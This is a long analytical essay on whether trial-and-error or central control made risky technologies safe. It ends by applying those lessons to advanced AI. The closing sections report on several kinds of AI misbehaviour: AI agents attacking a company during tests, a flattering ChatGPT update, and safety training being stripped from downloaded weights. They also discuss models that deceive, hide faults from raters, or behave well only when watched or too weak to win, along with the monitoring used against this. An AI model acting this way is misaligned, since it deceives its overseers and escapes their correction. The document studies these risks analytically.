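*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examines why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and global warming, and expected to find that regulators had bungled. In most of these cases they instead found a sensible mixture of precaution and learning. Regulators guarded against the worst outcome, erred on the side of caution, tested what they could, and then loosened or tightened the rules as they learned more. The DNA rules came closest to this ideal. Reactor rules began in much the same way but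 became stricter over time, which Morone and Woodhouse think happened because reactor accidents are harder to contain and to test.

They concluded that ordinary trial and error works only when mistakes are bearable and feedback is prompt and clear. Where these conditions are missing, they recommended creating them. For example, engineers can contain the damage from a mistake, or try several designs at once if testing them in turn would take too long. The wartime atomic bomb project tried several methods of enriching uranium at once.

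This is the most useful of the four theories, but the evidence for it is limited. Morone and Woodhouse give some of the credit to luck, and because none of their main cases ended in catastrophe, they couldn't check whether careless regulators would have done worse. Their nearest comparison is the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. Staff made many mistakes there and at Three Mile Island, but at Bhopal the cooling unit was off, the spare tank was full and the equipment for burning off gas was under repair. They also wrote that the threat to the ozone layer had eased, but by the time their book came out, British scientists had reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

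Charles Perrow, the sociologist with whom Sagan mostly agreed about nuclear accidents, was less hopeful. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls that Three Mile Island led him to look for causes in the structure of a system. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways no designer expected. In a tightly coupled system, a fault can spread before anyone stops it because there is "no slack or buffer or give" between the parts (Perrow's book, quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). He thought a system with both properties would occasionally fail, however careful its operators were. In *Normal Accidents*, he adds that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making the system more complex. He recommended dividing systems into separate modules and abandoning any system that could not be divided and might cause a catastrophe.

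This theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow himself blames Chernobyl, Fukushima and Bhopal mainly on managers who did not try hard enough to be safe. Investigators can nearly always find somebody who was careless, so it is hard to say which accidents support the theory. But the theory does help explain Wildavsky's exception, since a tightly coupled system is one where a small mistake can spread.

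### Six conditions

Together, the theories suggest that iteration works best when failures become visible quickly, people can trace their cause, and whoever can repair the design bears the consequences of failure. It also helps if a single failure is survivable, repairs can reach units already in use, and someone independent can report bad news.

Gunmakers learned to prevent burst barrels, which were obvious at once, but the makers of leaded petrol did not correct its harm, which took decades to show. Pesticides are a harder case, because Morone and Woodhouse found that people learned a good deal about them despite long delays. In the late nineteenth century, beekeepers complained that spraying killed their bees. Researchers enclosed a tree and its bees in a net, sprayed it as usual and found that most of the bees died, so experts told farmers to spray only after the blossom was over. But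 arsenic from the sprays was building up in the soil, and by the 1920s some orchards had more than forty times the natural level. One product can therefore cause some harms that show quickly and others that show very slowly. Later studies have also linked some of the pesticides that Morone and Woodhouse considered safer to problems in children's development.

Modifying the Comet airliner by guesswork after a crash did not prevent a second one, which shows why it matters to trace the cause. Steamboats are a counterexample. The "doctor" pump dealt with low water in the boilers while many rivermen still had the wrong theory about why low water was dangerous.

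The owners and makers of hijacked internet cameras had little reason to fix them, because the attacks harmed other companies. This fits the condition that whoever can repair the design should bear the losses from its failures. The Boeing 737 MAX fits less well. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent the two crashes, which cost it billions of dollars, but it didn't fix the software in time. A company may underestimate a loss it has never suffered, and its managers may care more about this year's sales.

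A boiler explosion could kill everyone nearby, but people could still improve the country's thousands of other boilers. A nuclear war might leave nobody able to use the lesson. With reactors, the chance to survive an accident and learn from it depends partly on design. The industry could learn from Three Mile Island, but the same accident might have been far worse in a plant without strong containment.

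The Slammer worm shows that a software fix does little good until customers install it. Social media companies can update their products for every user at once, but this has not made the products clearly safer. Conversely, gun makers can't easily repair guns they sold decades ago, yet burst barrels are now rare.

Independent reporting was decisive for leaded petrol, where Clair Patterson supplied evidence that the industry's own medical adviser had not. But reporting isn't enough unless someone can sort the warnings. Morone and Woodhouse write that information about the fault at the Davis-Besse plant reached the American nuclear regulator before Three Mile Island, but apparently got lost among thousands of other reports. Volunteers who maintain free software now have a similar problem with reports from AI models.

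The cases that the six conditions fail to explain show two further requirements. First, a repair must leave a product that people still want. Motorists wanted the knock-free engines that leaded petrol gave them, and gun owners want a weapon that works, so makers could not easily remove the danger without losing customers. Second, people have to agree on what counts as harm. Censors and Protestants, for example, disagreed about whether printing Protestant pamphlets was harmful.

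### Can a single authority learn?

According to *Carrying the Fire*, Wildavsky described trying to prevent dangers in advance as "a mode of control by a central mind". Whoever exercises that control needs feedback as much as a maker does. They must see failures and admit their own errors, and others must be able to replace them if they don't.

A central authority can sometimes learn more than scattered makers. Morone and Woodhouse suggest that the ideal for learning about reactors might be one manufacturer selling one standard design to one customer, as France nearly had. When one plant developed a fault, the owner would know to look for it in all the others. American utilities ran many partly custom-built reactors, so each had to learn a good deal for itself.

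A central body could also compare dangers that separate agencies handle. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that saving a life cost about $10,000 through cancer screening and $3 billion through one type of reactor equipment. The estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that shifting some money would almost certainly have saved lives. Morone and Woodhouse suggest that Congress decide all safety spending together.

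However, an authority that changes everything at once may not be able to tell what worked. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* discusses the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that a reform can be too large for the reformer to tell which causes had which effects. Researchers on American gun laws can compare states that act at different times, but regulators who introduce a rule everywhere on the same day lose that comparison. An authority can also withhold information. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled much of the data on fallout, and Soviet officials hid the Leningrad accident from operators at other plants.

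Governments find it easier to admit an error when they were too cautious. The National Institutes of Health loosened its rules on recombinant DNA once experiments looked safe, though this took years. Soviet officials had to explain deaths, and they blamed the operators for Chernobyl and bad meat for the anthrax outbreak. Democratic governments have a better record mainly because other institutions can overrule them. For example, a court overruled the Federal Communications Commission and allowed Americans to use the Hush-A-Phone.

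Replacing an authority is possible but slow. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission 28 years after creating it, and Parliament ended press licensing more than a century after Queen Mary gave the Stationers their powers. Soviet citizens had no peaceful way to replace the ministry that ran their reactors. Replacement can also make matters worse, as it did when the Nazis took over German radio.

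A single authority is still easiest to justify where people might not survive one failure. Preventing more countries from getting nuclear weapons doesn't require anyone to learn from a nuclear war. But the armed forces that already have the weapons need to learn from near misses, and their secrecy has made that harder.

### The cases compared

The entries in the table are judgements. "Part" means a condition held for some of the period or some kinds of failure, and a question mark means the entry is doubtful.

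| Case | Shows quickly | Cause traceable | Repairer pays | One failure survivable | Repair reaches units in use | Independent reports | Arrangement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Creator-led, then shared oversight | Much safer per mile |
| Aircraft | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly shared oversight | Much safer |
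| Leaded petrol | No | No | No | Yes? | Yes | Part | Creator-led until the 1970s | Decades of harm, then withdrawal |
| Gun barrels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Proof tests, compulsory in Britain | Bursts now rare |
| Gun misuse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly rules for users | Varies widely by country |
| Printing | No | Part? | No | Yes? | No | Part | Creator-led, then licensing in many places | Disputed |
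| Telephone attachments | Yes | Yes? | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Monopoly, then shared oversight | No proven harm to the network |
| Radio interference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Part? | Creator-led, then central licensing | Interference fell |
| Major software | Part | Yes | Part | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Mostly creator-led | Products safer, overall risk unclear |
| Cheap connected devices | No | Yes | No | Yes? | No | Part | Creator-led until recently | Poor |
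| Social media | No | Part? | Part | Yes? | Yes | Part | Mostly creator-led | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Part | Yes | Part? | No | Part | No | Single authority in each country | Near misses, no accidental nuclear explosion |
| US nuclear power | Part | Yes | Part | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Shared oversight | Few public deaths, if any |
| Soviet nuclear power | Part | Yes | No? | Part | No | No | Single authority | Chernobyl |
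| Recombinant DNA | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Scientists' pause, then shared oversight | No known public harm |
| Pathogen research | Part | Part | Part | No? | No? | Part | Mostly funding rules | Escapes and some deaths |

Aircraft meet nearly all the conditions and became much safer, while cheap connected devices meet few of them and did badly. But anyone who knows how a case ended will be tempted to fill in its row to match the outcome. Recombinant DNA has the most question marks because no known accident has tested the conditions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that the apparent success with recombinant DNA could be due to good management or luck.

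Gun misuse also meets most of the conditions, since everyone can see a shooting and learn who did it. The table therefore works much better for malfunctions than for misuse, where a murderer may try to get round a fix. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places risks that depend on people's behaviour among the hardest to manage, and mentions firearms as an instructive example.

### How much shared oversight explains

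Makers and governments usually shared oversight in the clearest successes, so supporters of creator-led iteration and supporters of centralised control can both cite them as evidence. Private makers designed the boiler pump, the jet airliner and the ground-warning device, while governments inspected the boilers, certified the aircraft and made airlines install the warning device.

The steamboat figures are the best guide to how much of the improvement in safety came from makers and owners and how much came from the law. Makers and owners made steamboats much safer before there was an effective law, and the 1852 law mostly sped up improvements that were already spreading.

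Aviation probably followed the same pattern, although nobody can measure it. Shared oversight deserves less credit in the cases of recombinant DNA and telephone attachments, because looser rules might have worked just as well.

Some technologies, such as American gun barrels and Microsoft Windows, needed very little oversight to become safer. In both cases, buyers suffered from the faults and could blame the maker. Government inspection adds less under those conditions.

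Oversight helps most when it provides something the market does not. The Farnborough scientists traced the cause of the Comet crashes, and NASA's reporting system collects warnings that pilots might otherwise keep to themselves. Europe's new security law gives camera makers a reason to fix flaws that harm other people.

Badly designed oversight can also remove a condition that iteration needs to make a technology safer. Morone and Woodhouse found that many people in the nuclear industry were afraid to propose safer designs, because opponents would say that the existing reactors weren't safe enough and regulators might order expensive changes to all of them. An inspector who depends on the maker for information, or who won't order a halt, may add little to what the maker would have done alone, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

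## How far past outcomes can predict future risk

Comparing the number of disasters under creator-led iteration and under centralised control can mislead even if the count is accurate, because governments tend to take over technologies that already look dangerous, and the worst disasters are too rare to give a reliable rate. The historical record is much more useful for understanding how disasters happen than for predicting how often they will happen.

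### When the state takes the dangerous cases

Suppose there are twenty technologies, ten with low hazards and ten with high ones, and that governments leave most of the low-hazard technologies to their makers and centralise control of most of the high-hazard ones.

| Starting hazard | Left to makers | Share ending in disaster | Centralised | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 10% | 2 | 5% |
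| High | 2 | 60% | 8 | 40% |
| All | 10 | 20% | 10 | 33% |

For makers, 10 per cent of eight technologies plus 60 per cent of two comes to 2 disasters in ten. For the authority, 5 per cent of two plus 40 per cent of eight comes to 3.3 in ten. Makers look safer overall, although the authority does better with both kinds of technology. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Similarly, patients die more often in intensive care than on ordinary wards because doctors send the sickest people there. A fairer comparison would assign all twenty technologies to each side in turn, giving 7 disasters for makers and 4.5 for the authority.

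This correction works only if someone knows how dangerous each technology was before anyone controlled it, and people at the time often misjudged it. Recombinant DNA looked dangerous in 1974, while a government panel saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. If a single authority had taken over recombinant DNA, it would now get credit for a safety record that the technology would probably have had anyway. Overestimating the initial danger in this way makes central control look better than it is, whereas applying it to technologies that were more dangerous to begin with makes it look worse. Rulers have also centralised technologies for reasons unrelated to safety, as they did with printing. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest across the real cases.

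### Eighty-one quiet years

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk of use is a constant *p*, the chance of 81 years in a row without use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent, which means any *p* above about 3.6 per cent. At a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, the chance of at least one use in the next 50 years is 1 − 0.964⁵⁰, or about 84 per cent.

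Much lower risks fit the record too.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, such as the novelist and scientist C.P. Snow's 1960 warning that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. But we can't tell from them whether nuclear war is unlikely this century or will probably come within a few decades.

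A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate. It treats every possible yearly risk, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely before any evidence. After *n* quiet years, the estimated risk for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. Each further quiet year lowers the estimate slightly, so the chance of 50 more quiet years is 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 131/132, which simplifies to 82/132, or about 62 per cent. The chance of at least one use in those 50 years is therefore about 38 per cent.

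The 84 per cent is the top of a range, while Laplace's 38 per cent is an average over all possible levels of risk, weighted by how well each fits the record. Laplace's figure also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks near 0 or 100 per cent and lowers the estimate to about 21 per cent. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

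All these figures also depend on the false assumptions that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the last. The risk was surely higher in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1995, and the number of nuclear states has grown from one to nine. The count also starts just after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it leaves out the only year in which anyone used the weapons. The near misses are further evidence, but to turn them into a probability we would need to know how often such an event would lead to war. A "use" could also mean one small bomb, so none of these figures is the chance of a war that destroys civilisation.

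### Wars and other extremes

Rates are even harder to estimate when events vary enormously in size. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether the relative peace since 1945 marks a real change, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths in these wars ranged from 1,000 to more than 16.6 million in the Second World War.

The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law. Clauset estimates that the chance of a war killing at least *x* soldiers is proportional to *x*^−0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Human heights don't follow a power law, but if they did and had the same average as now, Clauset calculates that one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured a few hundred of these Americans would probably miss the tallest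 people and badly underestimate the average.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed. He kept each war's real starting date and drew its size at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these histories still contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

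He then ran the simulation forward and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 before it stood out clearly from luck. Even with no large wars at all, it would stand out only a few decades sooner. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says a model that included who fought and why might shorten it. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

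These results don't show that the peace is luck, because with so few large wars the test could detect only a dramatic change. Clauset accepts that there is good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely. Europe may also have become more peaceful while other regions became less so, leaving the world total unchanged. Clauset counts total deaths rather than deaths per head because he sees little evidence that wars grow in step with population. Counting per head would nearly always show a decline.

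His model can't have held throughout history either. He told Nautilus that if it had, a war with a billion battle deaths should already have happened, so the rules must have changed at some point before 1823. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since started another large war.

A few decades of figures gave a fairly reliable estimate of the risk from steamboat explosions, because each one could kill only the people near the boiler. A technology whose accidents follow a power law is much harder to judge. It might have a good record for decades and then do most of its damage in a single event. Research on dangerous pathogens could be like this, since most laboratory escapes infect few people but one could start a pandemic.

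### Does survival hide the danger?

If an event had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back on it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this observer selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes. The paper mostly discusses natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

In the simplest example given by Ćirković and his co-authors, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Imagine 200 planets facing this risk. The catastrophe happens on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those. That leaves 110 planets where someone can study the past, and only 10 of them, or 1 in 11, have had a catastrophe. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the event gets deadlier, so Ćirković and his co-authors place no confidence in historical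 estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. For this reason they reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays.

The philosopher Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence of low risk, and that this cancels the bias. Adding 200 safer planets to the example shows how. Each has only a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, so 190 escape and 10 are hit, 1 of which has survivors. Suppose an astronomer doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on. If she finds no past catastrophe, the odds that her planet is dangerous rather than safe are 100 to 190. If she finds one, they are 10 to 1. The raw chances of escaping or being hit give the same odds, 50 to 95 and 50 to 5, so she doesn't need to account for survival.

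Thomas compares survivors to centenarians. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Ćirković and his co-authors in effect treat humanity like the first group, while Thomas's argument implies it is more like the second.

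*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online post, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It supposes two equally plausible worlds, one with a 99 per cent chance of nuclear extinction and one with a 10 per cent chance. Humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving in the first and a 90 per cent chance in the second, so someone who finds that humanity survived should favour the safer world by 90 to 1.

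Thomas's argument seems right, though he acknowledges that it rests on a disputed premise about how people should reason from their own existence. Those who reject it can use other evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the ages of planets. The Earth formed fairly late, which would be surprising if events that sterilise whole regions of space were common. According to Ćirković and his co-authors, this puts the rate of one such event below one in a billion per year.

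The dispute matters little for most technologies. If a country had destroyed one city with a nuclear weapon in 1985, plenty of historians would have survived to record it, so we don't need to correct the record of 81 quiet years for the fact that we survived. Ordinary gaps in the record are a bigger problem, such as accidents that governments hid and inventions that people abandoned before anyone wrote their history.

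### Choosing the cases

To estimate how often something happens, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Sandberg, a co-author of the anthropic shadow paper, reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies. He says the more successful ones include those aimed at nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, military weather modification and blinding lasers, while the less successful include those aimed at encryption, file sharing and recreational drugs.

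Restriction has therefore worked in all five cases involving weapons and failed in all three involving things that people can copy or make in a small room. A virus that someone could build from mail-order DNA belongs to both classes. Pooling them gives a success rate of 63 per cent, but that rate depends on which cases are included. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted it to. Adding that failure would lower the rate to 56 per cent, though we would know no more about viruses. The scoring is also debatable, since Sandberg says that none of the bans was watertight.

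AI Impacts lists technologies that people have held back from, including human cloning, research on altering the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It argues that stopping one field while the rest of society carries on is fairly normal. But AI Impacts chose these cases because progress stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how often attempts to stop a technology succeed. Some, such as cloning the most effective soldiers, probably had little appeal to begin with. AI Impacts acknowledges that most technologies face no ban, and that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

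In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, the blogger dynomight chose cases that suggest a gloomier conclusion. Richard Gatling hoped that his rapid-fire gun would let armies shrink, and Alfred Nobel hoped that a terrible enough weapon would make war impossible. Their stories show that inventors can badly misjudge how people will use their work, but not how often this happens. A blogger looking for inventors whose hopes came true could have found plenty. Even Nobel's case is mixed, because dynomight says people used dynamite overwhelmingly for construction and mining.

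Researchers who restrict the comparison to one technology must still choose which episodes to study. In a 2025 review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz found that scholars chose very different episodes. Some studied wartime secrecy, others the failed plan for a world authority, and others the regulation of power plants. Scholars who studied the same episode could also draw different lessons. Katja Grace thought the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts at secrecy had at best limited success but made other physicists more aware of how people might use their research. Toby Ord stressed that Soviet spies had obtained the secrets, and concluded that no laboratory should count on secrecy to give it time for safety work later. Nuclear technology also developed only once, so nobody can see what a different policy would have achieved.

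Hatz reasonably argues that the comparison can supply useful concepts, warnings and bolder proposals even when the technologies differ, but none of these uses gives a probability of future harm.

### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that humanity's record so far may owe a lot to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they don't know what remains in the urn and can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

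Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. Some of the world's billions of people would have done so. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to make, but physicists could not have been sure of that before they had done the work. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing relations between states. For the worst cases he considers watching everyone all the time, though he acknowledges that such powers could lead to tyranny. Creator-led iteration can't deal with a black ball, because the first failure isn't survivable.

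The safe record so far is only weak evidence against his hypothesis. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that people have made 1,000 important inventions without drawing a black ball. By the calculation used for the quiet years, up to 0.3 per cent of the balls could still be black, and the chance of drawing one in the next 1,000 draws could be as high as 95 per cent. Laplace's rule puts that chance at about 50 per cent. The record doesn't support the hypothesis either, since it fits an urn with no black balls equally well. Because the hypothesis sets no date, no run of safe inventions could refute it.

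A common criticism is that technologies, unlike balls in an urn, affect one another. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) shares Bostrom's worry about ruinous inventions, which he calls "recipes for ruin". But he points out that whether something is ruinous depends on what else exists. A virus that would devastate one population may do little to one with immunity. Sandberg notes that if people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. He therefore wants to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen thinks some recipes for ruin could be extremely difficult to defend against, whatever else people had invented, and the only protection would then be to avoid discovering them.

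Other critics object to the remedy of a global authority that watches every laboratory. Such an authority could hide a weapons programme of its own, as the Soviet government did, and nobody outside it could expose the programme. AI Impacts, discussing a long pause in AI, doubts that lasting restraint needs a police state. It argues that research centres are hard to rebuild in another country, and that an institution lasts only if each new generation believes it is worth keeping. This is plausible for expensive projects such as reactors, but much less reassuring for a weapon that one person could make at home, which is the case that worries Bostrom and where Sandberg expects bans to fail.

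Nielsen suspects that people judge the hypothesis largely by instincts from their training. Physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power matter may contain, which many economists lack. If he is right, confidence on either side is weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

### Mechanisms and counterexamples

History can still show how things go wrong, and one case can be enough. British scientists needed only one Comet fuselage to find metal fatigue, and engineers could then check any other pressurised aircraft for it. The six conditions for successful iteration are likewise more useful as questions about a new technology than as a score. Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or when few people want it. A forecaster can also check for these patterns without deciding whether the technology counts as a weapon.

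A mechanism usually shows whether a risk will rise or fall but not by how much, and another mechanism may outweigh it. For example, trade may make war less likely, but Clauset points out that globalisation may also be linked to nationalism, which can cause wars.

History can also refute claims that something is impossible, because one counterexample is enough. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, so nuclear disarmament is possible. Steamboats became much safer before there was an effective law, so safety doesn't always require regulation. In 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them on the battlefield. Sandberg quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that this was the first such ban since the one on exploding bullets in 1868. Early bans are therefore possible, but the 127-year gap suggests that they are rare.

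The lack of a precedent proves much less. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But all those weapons relied on chemical reactions, so his experience was of very little use in judging a bomb that split atoms.

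## Applying the record to advanced AI

An AI company can withdraw a faulty model within hours if the model runs only on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Whether trial and error can make AI safe therefore depends partly on how companies release their models and partly on whether anyone notices a fault in time. Neither AI makers nor government officials did very well in two cases from 2026. In June, the US government briefly controlled who could use a new model. In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) attacked one company during another company's tests.

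### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing steadily stronger models gives people time to adapt and lets the company learn from quick feedback. Yann LeCun expresses the same hope when he compares AI with turbojets.

Creator-led iteration worked in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the update, whereas a boilermaker could not have replaced every boiler in the country in a week. But OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests had looked good. It released the update even though some of its testers felt that something was off. Users noticed the flattery because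 it was extreme, and they might have enjoyed a milder version for years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because businesses have to reorganise their work around it and move carefully where mistakes have serious consequences. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict access to the models. A persuasive email can be used for marketing or fraud, and the model writing it has no way to distinguish the two, so they think society should rely more on email filters and similar defences.

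Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a model that causes harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Some adoption has also been fast. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments.

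### Open models and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, worries more about who controls the models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he objected to proposals to license the development of the most capable ones. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a licensing board would allow the public only a narrow, filtered service. The few people with full access would have a large advantage, which would grow as they used the model to build better ones. He expected everyone else who wanted power to try to steal the model, buy their way in or take over the board.

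He would regulate risky uses instead, such as those in medicine, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. The history of licensing partly supports his fear, since the Stationers' Company and AT&T both used their control against competitors.

Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The July attack makes this hard to defend. He could reply that running a test counts as use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is much closer to the oversight he opposed.

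In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), supporters argue that only an open-weight model truly belongs to its user, that criminals will get powerful models anyway, and that everyone else can use them for defence. This resembles the gun-rights argument for dispersal. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. That condition may soon exclude the best ones, since the industry, according to Alexander, expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

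### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are numbers that determine how it responds, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Someone who has the files can run the model on their own hardware without contacting its maker. They can also share exact copies, which still work if the maker deletes the original. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate.

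Makers of ordinary software have the same problem with old copies, but their users usually install security patches because the patches protect them. A repair that makes a model refuse to help criminals protects other people, so a criminal has no reason to install it. A criminal can also remove the safeguards the model came with. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's later models for less than $200.

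Developers also can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so they receive little feedback. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No company could stop such a worm by switching off a server. Matias and Zhang therefore want someone other than the developers to collect incident reports.

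Openness still has safety benefits. Outside researchers can study the model directly, as Matt Blaze studied the Clipper chip, and defenders can use it without asking a company's permission. But releasing a model's weights is permanent, so the developer needs to judge the danger beforehand, whereas it can reverse a mistaken decision about a model it hosts.

### Faults that nobody sees

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. He thinks people will probably survive if iteration can solve this problem. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he therefore urges researchers to concentrate on the cases where iteration fails.

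Iteration can fail because training hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. They stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A model's rating can improve because a fault is gone or because raters can no longer see it.

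People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Other faults take too long to appear, and his example is leaded petrol.

He considers the objection that companies hide problems all the time without killing everyone, and replies that wiping out humanity with twentieth-century technology was hard. His reply explains why a hidden fault in AI could be worse, but not why people would fail to find it. Clair Patterson did expose the harm from leaded petrol, although decades late.

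Max Harms, another alignment researcher, agrees that iterating towards a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be reckless and probably fail, but he doubts that failure is certain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he imagines a very cautious team that monitors an AI's reasoning, sets traps for it and tests how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. He estimates a 25 per cent chance of ruin from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what people want. If these dangers are independent, the team's chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

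Harms says he is only thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on whether the three failures tend to happen together. The chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent if they do, perhaps because a careless team would suffer all of them, or zero if they tend to happen separately.

A critic replied in the comments that trainers can reward a model for seeming to search its own reasoning for faults, but can't check whether it really does. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where a pupil might cheat on one test, but each harder test the pupil passes is some evidence of understanding. That inference is reasonable when pupils can't tell whether the teacher is watching, but much less reasonable for an AI that can tell when it is being watched.

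Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can correct an AI while it is too weak to overpower them, but that those corrections must still work in the first AI that can, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. The two compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

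Critics answer that AI may improve gradually, so each model would let developers practise for a slightly stronger one. The value of that practice depends on why the AI behaves well. Good behaviour that results from successful training will probably continue in the next model, but if an AI behaves well because it would lose a fight, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do once it could win.

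### Waiting for the first small disaster

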